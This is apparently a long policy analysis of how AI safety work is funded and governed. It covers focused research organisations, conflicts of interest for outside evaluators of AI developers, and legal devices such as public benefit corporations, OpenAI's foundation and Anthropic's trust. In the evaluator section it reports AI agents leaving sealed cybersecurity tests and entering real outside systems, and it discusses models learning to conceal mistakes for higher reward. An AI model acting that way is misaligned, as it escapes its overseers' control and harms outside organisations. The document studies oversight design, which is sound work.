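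Verification hardware could suit an FRO. IFP describes a device that combines a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor. The report *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes four projects, including a working enclosure and a trustworthy processor. An FRO with 20 engineers at $250,000 each would cost $25 million over five years, before equipment. Its milestones might include a prototype after two years and a test in which outside attackers fail to open the enclosure undetected. A general study of AI verification would be a poor fit, because nobody could say in advance what would count as finishing it.

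Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to set up focused research organizations (FROs), which *Focused Research Organizations* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) describes as non-profit start-ups. Convergent reports on its *About us* page that almost a dozen FROs have received almost $400 million from more than 30 funders. If there are 11, the average would be at most about $36 million each, far more than an ordinary university grant. The FROs are subsidiaries of Convergent, which continues to help with their operations and governance.

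Most focused research organisations work on general science. Cultivarium, for example, is a five-year project to make 170,000 kinds of microorganism usable in synthetic biology. According to MIT, it has released software that uses a microbe's genome to predict how to grow it. E11 Bio has mapped part of a mouse's hippocampus with a new method.

The best-known result is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Google DeepMind used it in 2024 to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean began at Microsoft Research in 2013, a decade before its FRO existed, so it is weaker evidence for FROs than it looks. But the FRO shows that donors can pay for a full-time team to improve software that thousands of people use for free.

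### What the AI safety projects have delivered

The two AI safety projects that received SFF money through Convergent in 2026 are harder to judge. Atlas Computing received $2.78 million. Unlike an FRO, it looks for neglected risks from AI and tries to create organisations to deal with them. Its chief executive, Evan Miyazono, is designing an FRO with Convergent, according to Atlas Computing's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*. The new team would build tools for writing and checking formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program must do. Engineers could then prove that a program meets its specification, instead of searching for bugs one at a time.

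Miyazono (2026) reported early results in *Atlas Computing updates*. An Atlas researcher had launched the website of CSLib, a project to express undergraduate computer science in Lean, and had started to formalise a library that Amazon's cloud business uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Atlas had also published lists of problems for future organisations to solve, including about 20 in cybersecurity. These are useful beginnings, but in February 2026 Atlas was still recruiting and raising money for its main plan.

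Jason Gross, a researcher at Atlas, ran experiments which suggested that current AI could make real progress on this kind of verification, then left to start a company, Theorem Labs. If the company builds the tools, Atlas may still have achieved its aim, because Miyazono says he will choose whatever organisational form is most likely to solve the problem.

SFF lists the purpose of Oath Technologies' $2.98 million grant only as general support. The grant shows that SFF's evaluators had confidence in the team, but the list includes no milestones by which other donors could judge the team's progress.

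### What happens when the team disbands?

An organisation with a closing date has less reason to invent new work for itself. In *Outcome-Shaped Organizations*, the blogger zachill gives the example of Freedom to Marry, which won its campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States and then closed as planned. His better explanation for why few charities do the same is that donors expect reports on activities, and charities plan their programmes, budgets and jobs as if the work will continue. He also partly blames tax law, which requires charities to describe their activities and report on them every year. That is unconvincing, because a US charity may close whenever its board chooses, as long as its remaining assets go to charitable purposes.

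A closing date is riskier for software than for a campaign. A dataset remains useful for years if somebody pays to store it, but a security tool becomes dangerous when nobody fixes newly discovered flaws. Two engineers at $250,000 a year each could maintain the tool for ten years for $5 million. In the $25 million example, the funders would have to raise a fifth more at the start or find a university, charity or company willing to take over. Convergent could take over its own FROs' software, since it will outlast them, but it would need new donations to pay the engineers.

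A fixed term may also make it harder to recruit and keep staff. An engineer who joins a five-year project in its fourth year will soon need another job, and the best people may leave before the tool's final tests. Funders could offer a bonus to staff who stay until the end, which charity law allows if total pay is reasonable.

Gamick writes that Convergent has "proven that the model works". She has shown that FROs can attract donors and produce tools, but not that they produce more than ordinary grants would have. A fair comparison would require giving similar teams the same money through a university and then counting who used the results. Convergent opened only in 2021, so few of its FROs have had time to finish a five-year term, and nobody can yet know how well their tools will last after the FROs end.

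### State research bodies

Governments can also pay for results that they give away, as two UK bodies do. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) mostly pays outside teams, and it commissioned the open report on verification hardware. The AI Security Institute employs its own researchers to study and test advanced AI, and also makes some grants.

| | ARIA | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
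| Pay | Not tied to civil service scales | Civil service pay, with extra allowances for technical staff |
| Speed | Exempt from public procurement rules | Follows government rules on hiring and buying |
| Access to unreleased AI models | No special access | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Political exposure | Ministers may not dissolve it before 2032 | Part of a government department, which can change its remit |

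ARIA has much of the freedom of a private funder, but it does not always pay for public goods. It also funds partners who help scientists start companies, and received almost 200 applications for this role, according to ARIA (2026). One partner is Fifty Years, the venture fund that invested in Elicit and Apollo. Its founder, Seth Bannon, said that nobody else was willing to support such risky work before a company existed, although his own firm had joined the programme he was praising.

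The AI Security Institute's advantage is that developers have let it test models before release, and that it can work with intelligence agencies on threats a charity could not lawfully study in detail. But it has less freedom than a charity to choose its priorities. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. Research on losing control of AI continued after that change, but a later government could cut that research without closing the institute.

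## Can an evaluator take money from the company it tests?

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models at taxpayers' expense, but most outside evaluators have to find their own income. AI developers could easily pay them and need a credible verdict on their models, but they also have the most to lose from a bad one.

### Why developers need outside evaluators

Demand for evaluators rose sharply after AI agents broke out of several tests in 2026. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had left supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered the real systems of outside organisations. METR and Redwood Research documented the OpenAI incident, and METR then began to investigate the Anthropic one. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised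 to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary commitments that includes outside audits. On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called the standards "morally binding".

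The companies seem free to decide who counts as an auditor. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* found in October that nobody had settled how evaluators would earn money, what they could see or whom they would report to. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has since signed agreements with four assessors it chose (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and says the agreements support its commitments under the Accord.

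Illinois requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the state's AI safety law. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies. The auditor must have proven competence, including technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also has rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the audit report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York regulate the same developers but do not require independent audits.

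The bill that became the Illinois law barred any financial interest between auditor and developer except the audit fee, which could not depend on the audit's result (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). A developer therefore cannot pay a bonus for a clean report, but it still chooses its auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

California is preparing for audits but does not yet require them. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for the organisations that would employ evaluators and another that creates a register of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise on whether developers should have to let evaluators into their offices, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

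### How a developer can reward leniency

An evaluator can have a financial reason to write a false report even if the developer never offers a bribe. Suppose the evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points. Honesty would then cost the evaluator $300,000 in expected profit over the next year alone. If a regulator re-checks one report in five and always recognises a false one, the penalty must exceed $1.5 million to make lying unprofitable.

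An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the testing fee. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer, and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

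Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's findings will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, who want to fix problems during training. This work is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing.

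A developer can also reward an evaluator with access. An evaluator that accepts no fee still needs unreleased models, training records and conversations with staff, and the developer can restrict that access next time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the resulting balance of power as lopsided. Employees may also become cautious about talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

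### A charity, a company and a government institute

METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR currently states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model use. It also has a standing rule against accepting donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, whereas its statement about company funding describes only its record to date.

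That rule could cost METR a lot of money, because much of the new funding that may reach the field belongs to Anthropic's employees, and METR cannot take it while they work there. METR also needs researchers who understand how developers train their models, so it has to compete with the developers for staff, as its founder, Beth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. By contrast, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits, has accepted gifts from employees of leading AI companies (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). Its founder, Miles Brundage, regards those donors as insiders who want more accountability.

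Donors who don't work for the company being tested can also have conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn gave METR at least $775,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) identifies him as an investor in Anthropic who wants a moratorium on frontier AI development. He could want a favourable report on Anthropic because he owns shares in it, or a critical one because it might help the case for a moratorium. Having many other donors protects METR better than trying to guess which motive is stronger.

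Apollo Research, now a PBC, gets money from investors, customers and grants. Under its published norms, nobody with a financial interest in a developer may work on that developer's evaluation, and Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its results. The first rule works well for an employee who owns OpenAI shares. It would not help if Apollo came to depend on OpenAI's fees, because everyone with shares in Apollo would then gain from keeping OpenAI as a client. Apollo may also be tempted to be too critical, because a finding that developers monitor their agents badly could help sell its product, Watcher.

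A government institute does not lose income when it criticises a developer. However, both the UK institute, AISI, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements. AISI has said it wants to retest a model after significant changes, such as new tools or further training, but a developer that disliked the last result could decline. Ministers may also want the developer to build data centres in their country.

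| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Charity | PBC | Part of a government department |
| Income | Donations; no money from AI companies | Investors, customers and grants | Taxes |
| Access | At OpenAI, records and versions of the model from one large training run | At OpenAI, selected models, training data and approved staff | Unreleased models, if developers agree |
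| Publication | Publishes assessments and discloses conflicts it could not remove | Publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | Publishes results, but the government can withhold sensitive ones |
| Conflict rules | No gifts from employees of frontier AI companies | Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not evaluate it | Civil service rules |

An evaluator that is a charity can still take developers' money. Epoch AI, a charity, lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024 among its paid work.

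### Evaluators inside the developer

Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators in several essays published around the end of September 2026. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators therefore need lasting access comparable to an employee's. Under Apollo's principles, evaluators should also assess specific claims about safety and report the results publicly.

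Training records can reveal problems that tests of the finished model may miss. Apollo Research proposes examining versions of a model saved during training, the tasks it practised on, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. If a model learned to conceal mistakes because doing so earned higher scores, those records might show this even if the final model behaved perfectly under test.

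OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, announced in November, puts part of this into practice. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months examining four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

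The rule on conversations is stricter. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but might not know what.

This access is much less than an employee has. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time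 (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

The other agreements are narrow too. METR had proposed a broader survey, but it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is roughly the check Illinois will require from 2028.

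### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The law there required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor from those the regulator had approved.

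The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one group the old system continued. In the other, they changed several things at once:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid every auditor the same fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers returned to some plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these re-checks showed them to be.

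Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was about 59%. A suspicious number of readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the old system had led auditors who were capable of honest work to report falsely.

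The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had reason to expect that the regulator, which could close them, would now learn how much they really emitted.

The experiment does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers made them all at once. Central payment without re-checks might have removed auditors' reason to lie without giving them a reason to work hard. The fixed fee was also higher than many plants had been paying, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford to do the job properly.

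### What carries over to AI

Illinois is about to create a market much like Gujarat's old one, in which the company under inspection chooses and pays an approved type of auditor. Gujarat's auditors gave in to the pressure to be lenient even though a second measurement could expose them. An AI evaluator's leniency would be harder to prove, so the temptation may be greater.

The re-checks are the hardest part to copy. An engineer can check a chimney reading with a second probe, but researchers have no agreed unit for a model's tendency to scheme. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. A second team could still repeat a measurement of hacking ability if the developer kept the same version of the model and the first team recorded its methods, but two honest teams could easily disagree about whether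 a safety plan is adequate.

Random assignment would also work less well here than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors. The Accord has six signatories, and only a few organisations can examine how a frontier model was trained. Suppose five evaluators have the skills, but one has a joint business with the developer and another has taken its investment. The developer would know that one of the remaining three will come, and could offer future work to all of them.

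Finally, the Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could act, whereas auditors under the Accord may report mainly to the developer's board. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that officials should also be able to verify the companies' compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If neither officials nor the board acts on a bad report, honest auditing won't make the model any safer.

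### Separating payment from choice

A pooled levy would let developers pay for audits without paying any auditor directly. For example, a law could collect $60 million a year from six developers in proportion to their revenue. The pool could fund 12 audits at $5 million each, two per developer. What a developer owed would not depend on whether its last report was harsh or kind. The levy needs to be compulsory, because a developer could threaten to leave a voluntary pool.

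A pool does little good if the developer still chooses who receives the money. A regulator could assign the evaluator, at random where several are suitable, and forbid it from taking other work from that developer for a few years afterwards. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge which evaluators are competent. It might also have to reject the best-qualified team because of that team's business ties, which will be a drawback until the field has more evaluators.

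Many proposals in the United States rely on licensed private verifiers instead. In Gillian Hadfield's version, called regulatory markets, the government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to judge whether developers meet them. Developers must buy this oversight. The non-profit Fathom has turned a related idea by Dean Ball into model legislation, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Supporters say that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI too poorly to write good safety rules, and that competition between verifiers could improve verification methods.

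Competition could also make verifiers more lenient. If three verifiers have licences and one is known to pass nearly everyone, a developer in a hurry will hire that one. The government can threaten to withdraw that verifier's licence, but first it has to notice that the verdicts are wrong. Gujarat's approved auditors faced a similar threat and still filed false reports. Licensing is much more promising if the regulator also assigns verifiers to developers and repeats a sample of their tests.

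A draft federal bill from June 2026 would require developers to hire a verifier licensed by CAISI. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the bill's audits would cover whether a developer's precautions are adequate, which is a broader question than whether the developer follows its own plan. Assessing adequacy leaves more room for judgement, so the choice of verifier would matter even more than in Illinois.

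### Inspections between rival developers

Developers employ many of the people best able to inspect a frontier model and own the computers needed for the work. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that handles Tallinn's grants to other companies, is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million to a non-governmental organisation that gets developers to inspect each other. The inspections would look for dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model or an AI system escaping its test environment.

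*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) describes three parties to each inspection. An independent supervisor with auditing expertise starts the inspection and takes responsibility for it on the public's behalf. The supervisor hires a rival developer as a contractor to supply experts, computing power and AI. The developer under inspection agrees to take part to improve its security and earn trust. For instance, if Google helped inspect OpenAI, Google would answer to the supervisor. If OpenAI helped inspect Google, that would be a separate inspection with its own three roles.

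Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million. He has also offered up to $5 million more, at $1 for every $2 from other funders, so if they put in $10 million, the prize reaches $20 million. The money would let a supervisor start without a fee from the developer it inspects. But a prize for starting inspections does not pay for them every year, and a supervisor that later turned to developers for its running costs would have the usual conflict of interest.

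Rivals have little reason to flatter each other in a single inspection. If they inspect each other every year, each may learn to overlook the other's problems in return for the same favour. A rival might also exaggerate a problem to delay a competitor's product, or learn trade secrets during the visit. The supervisor can limit these dangers by writing the report itself and having its own staff check the most important findings. It therefore needs enough expertise to overrule the rival's engineers, who may know far more than it does.

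Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is another reason for the supervisor to choose the inspectors without consulting the prize's funders. Otherwise, a supervisor that found a serious flaw at OpenAI would have to explain why an investor in OpenAI's main rival had paid for the search.

### Legal form or source of payment?

The source of an evaluator's payment matters more than its legal form. METR and Epoch are both charities, but only Epoch has taken developers' money for evaluations, and a company paid from a compulsory pool could have less reason to please developers than either of them. Legal form still has some effect, because a charity's staff cannot grow rich by keeping a large client happy, and a developer cannot invest in a charity or buy one. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is a company, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying a company.

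Who pays an evaluator matters less than who chooses it and controls its access. METR takes no money from OpenAI, but its assessment was still narrower than the one it proposed. An evaluator could safely take a developer's money if someone else chose it, guaranteed its access and protected its right to publish. Neither the Accord nor the Illinois law takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. Until a law does, evaluators that publicly judge a developer should get their funding elsewhere, and their reports should list what the developer refused to let them see.

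## What legal devices tie a company to its mission?

An outside evaluator can report that a company has neglected safety, but only the company's leaders can change what it does, and they answer to its directors. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and shareholders who want profit have little reason to choose directors who will sacrifice it. Founders can weaken this pressure by changing what directors may consider, who elects them or how much investors can gain.

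### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Luthien are all public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Under the statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, their directors must balance profit, the public benefit named in the charter, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, but the statute sets no weights. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that directors could give profit a weight of a third or only a fifth. They could also give it most of the weight.

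This law gives directors more freedom but gives hardly anyone more power over them. A decision meets the duty if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something that some people of sound judgement would approve. The people the public benefit is meant to help cannot sue. Shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the company or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

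Shareholders of a private PBC worth $1 billion therefore need at least $20 million in shares to sue. At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million limit applies and shareholders need only about one share in 750,000. Shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary Delaware company need no minimum holding, according to H2O, a library of open legal textbooks. A PBC's charter can also protect directors from paying damages over the balance they strike, unless they had a conflict of interest.

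A PBC must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts and an assessment. The board chooses the standards, and the company does not have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it. Founders who want more scrutiny can use the charter to require an annual public report and an outside review.

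Dropping PBC status is fairly easy. Delaware used to require a special vote, and Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still lists a section on it, but the change now follows the ordinary procedure for amending a charter. The board proposes it, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. Investors with 60% of the votes and a friendly board could therefore end the duty to balance. If the founders had written a two-thirds requirement into the charter, the holders of the other 40% could stop them.

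Public benefit corporation (PBC) status helps directors who already want to protect the mission but does little to restrain those who don't. The stronger devices affect who sits on the board.

### Control by a non-profit parent

OpenAI began as a charity and set up a company in 2019 to raise money from investors. The charity's board had complete control of the company, according to legal scholar Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). Most board members had to be independent, meaning they owned no shares in the company. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, could send an observer to board meetings but had no vote.

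Since October 2025, OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed every director of OpenAI's public benefit corporation. The Foundation's safety and security committee can veto the company's decisions on safety and security. The company's charter also requires directors to put the mission ahead of profit in those decisions, so their usual duty to balance profit against the mission and other interests applies only to other decisions.

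Investors cannot remove the Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise it, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they would have the will, money or political influence to intervene effectively. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). A committee member who approved a launch as a company director is unlikely to then veto it.

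Foundations outside AI have controlled large companies for decades. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the shareholder-elected directors of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, and its control deters takeovers. According to research that Fried and Reiter cite, the company pursues profit much as its competitors do. This is good evidence that a foundation can oversee a successful business. But the foundation needs the company's dividends to pay for medical research, so its example is weak evidence that a foundation would give up profit for its mission. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, might require it to stop a profitable product.

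The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a sharper conflict with Unilever, which bought it in 2000. Unilever had accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. The decision led to boycotts and lawsuits and harmed Unilever's investors. In 2022 Unilever gave that company the right to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

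Fried and Reiter call people with this kind of power guardians. Most critics expect guardians to give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, because nobody can dismiss them and they have no financial reason to choose well. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have guardians and a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to estimate how often guardians fail badly, though they can show that it sometimes happens.

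### OpenAI's cap on returns

Until its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI also limited what investors and employees could earn from their stakes. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and anything above that went to the charity. If an investor put in $10 million and the stake grew to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would get $500 million. Later investors had lower caps. The press reported a limit of 20 times for the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019.

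OpenAI's profit cap was supposed to share the company's gains with the public and make owners less eager to sacrifice safety for the last dollar of profit, but it gave nobody a vote. The restructuring appears to have removed the cap, since all owners now hold ordinary shares that rise in value with the company. The charity controlled the company and could agree to the change, even though it meant losing a possible source of money for the charity's purpose.

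### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic became a public benefit corporation, but its leaders thought this was not enough to tie it to its mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors of such a corporation can consider the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. In 2023 the company therefore gave some of the power to elect directors to a trust with no financial interest in its success.

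The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and according to Anthropic, the trustees now choose new members in consultation with the company. They hold special Class T shares, which let them elect and remove some of the company's directors. Morley and colleagues' *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's legal designers, describes how this power would grow from one director out of five to two and then three. Anthropic introduced the power in stages so that it could correct the experimental design before the trust controlled the board.

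Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major decisions, but the trust cannot veto them. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. It would have to persuade the directors to do so or replace the ones it elects. Some board decisions need more than a simple majority, according to Gioino. If such a decision needed four votes out of five, the trust's three directors could block it but would need one more vote to pass it.

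Anthropic's board or its other shareholders can change the trust's rules if the trustees agree. The 2023 design also included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required majority rising as the trust gained power. Jesse Fried told Gioino that this makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. Fear of removal could also stop them from making an expensive decision that safety requires.

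*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay by a critic, raised the concern that shareholders could easily overrule the trust. The essay was later updated with a report that Amazon and Google own no voting shares, so they would not count towards the majority needed to do so. Excluding them keeps two powerful suppliers out of the decision, but it also lowers the number of shares the remaining shareholders need.

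Anthropic's stock market listing also gave power to its seven co-founders. They control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the public's shares together carry 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders decides how to vote the share. If all seven take part, four founders can outvote every other shareholder on those matters and choose the directors whom the trust does not.

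Anthropic employees other than the founders can vote on a few special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust may therefore be better protected from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

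The founders' control will end once most of them have gone and the Class F share has disappeared. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. With one group up for election each year, a hostile investor would normally need two elections to replace a majority. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T shares, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

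### Mission directors and founders' votes

A small company that does not want to create a trust can reserve board seats for mission directors, as Apollo Research did with the third and sixth seats on its board. These directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January 2026. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. Apollo's announcement includes no rules for electing or removing mission directors.

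The power of two such directors on a board of six depends on the voting rules. If everyone attends and the other four vote together, the two cannot stop a product launch, which needs only a simple majority. They could block a sale of the company or a change to its purpose if the charter requires at least five votes for those decisions.

| Rule for a sale or change of purpose | Votes needed | Can the two mission directors block it? | Can they block a product launch? |
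|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 of 6 | No | No |
| Two-thirds majority | 4 of 6 | No | No |
| Three-quarters majority | 5 of 6 | Yes | No |
| Mission directors' veto | 4 of 6, including at least one mission director | Yes | No |

On a board of six, a two-thirds rule is no stricter than a simple majority, because both require four votes. Under either rule, the two mission directors need one ally to block a decision, since a three-to-three vote fails. A three-quarters rule lets them block it alone, but it gives the same power to any other pair of directors. If the rule also covered dismissing the chief executive, two directors loyal to investors could protect one who had abandoned safety. A veto held only by the mission directors avoids that problem.

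None of these rules lets the mission directors start anything. To close a dangerous project that is already running, they would need two allies. The charter could help by requiring the board to approve every major launch under the veto rule. No major launch could then go ahead without the consent of at least one mission director.

The power to remove mission directors matters as much as the directors' voting rights. If ordinary shareholders elect these directors, investors with a majority can replace them with people who never object. A safer charter would let an independent body choose the directors and would require that body's consent to abolish their seats.

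Luthien's charter lets a "Mission Guardian Entity" elect one director, but Luthien has postponed the appointment, with no deadline, so that it can adapt the structure as it grows. Until the appointment is made, the seat gives nobody any power. Filling it may become harder once later investors have seats and reasons to oppose another independent vote.

In the meantime, Luthien's founders rely on special shares that carry seven votes each. If all other shares have one vote, the founders keep a voting majority as long as they own more than 12.5% of the company. With 20% of the shares, they would have about 64% of the votes. These shares protect the company from investors, but they protect the mission only as long as the founders want to protect it. Both founders have signed pledges to the mission, which are useful evidence of their intentions but give no outsider a vote.

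### Can guardians resist money and expertise?

Weiss doubts that these devices reliably protect the public, mainly because a company depends on people whose power does not come from votes. Venture investors usually pay in stages, so they can demand changes when a start-up runs short of cash. Large technology companies can withhold computing power or training data. A founder whose knowledge seems irreplaceable can threaten to leave. OpenAI's board had full legal control when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but it took him back within five days.

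Even guardians who care only about the public may give in, as an example in Weiss's article shows. A company is about to release a product, and a safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 units. Its only investor threatens to shut the company down unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. Closing the company would have a value of zero. The last column below adds a manager, not in Weiss's example, who would release any profitable product.

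| Value without the feature | Value with it | Guardian, no pressure | Guardian under pressure | Profit-seeking manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | 0 (no release) | 0 (no release) | −15 |
| −5 | 5 | 5 | 0 (no release) | −5 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, the guardian gives up the safety feature because an imperfect product is better than none. Weiss is right that society loses 10 units because of the investor's pressure and that legal control cannot prevent this. But the comparison with the profit-seeking manager also supports having guardians, because they refuse to release the two harmful products, although they do no better than the manager with a product that is useful on balance. The harmful products matter most because Anthropic designed its trust for rare decisions with extreme consequences, not daily business.

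The threat also has to be believable, because an investor who closes a company loses money, and a company with other funding can refuse. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, according to thezvi, so no single investor could easily pressure it by withholding money. It depends much more on suppliers of computing power, and has committed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. Neither supplier has ordinary voting rights, but both could put pressure on the company. A small safety start-up with six months of cash is far more exposed to pressure.

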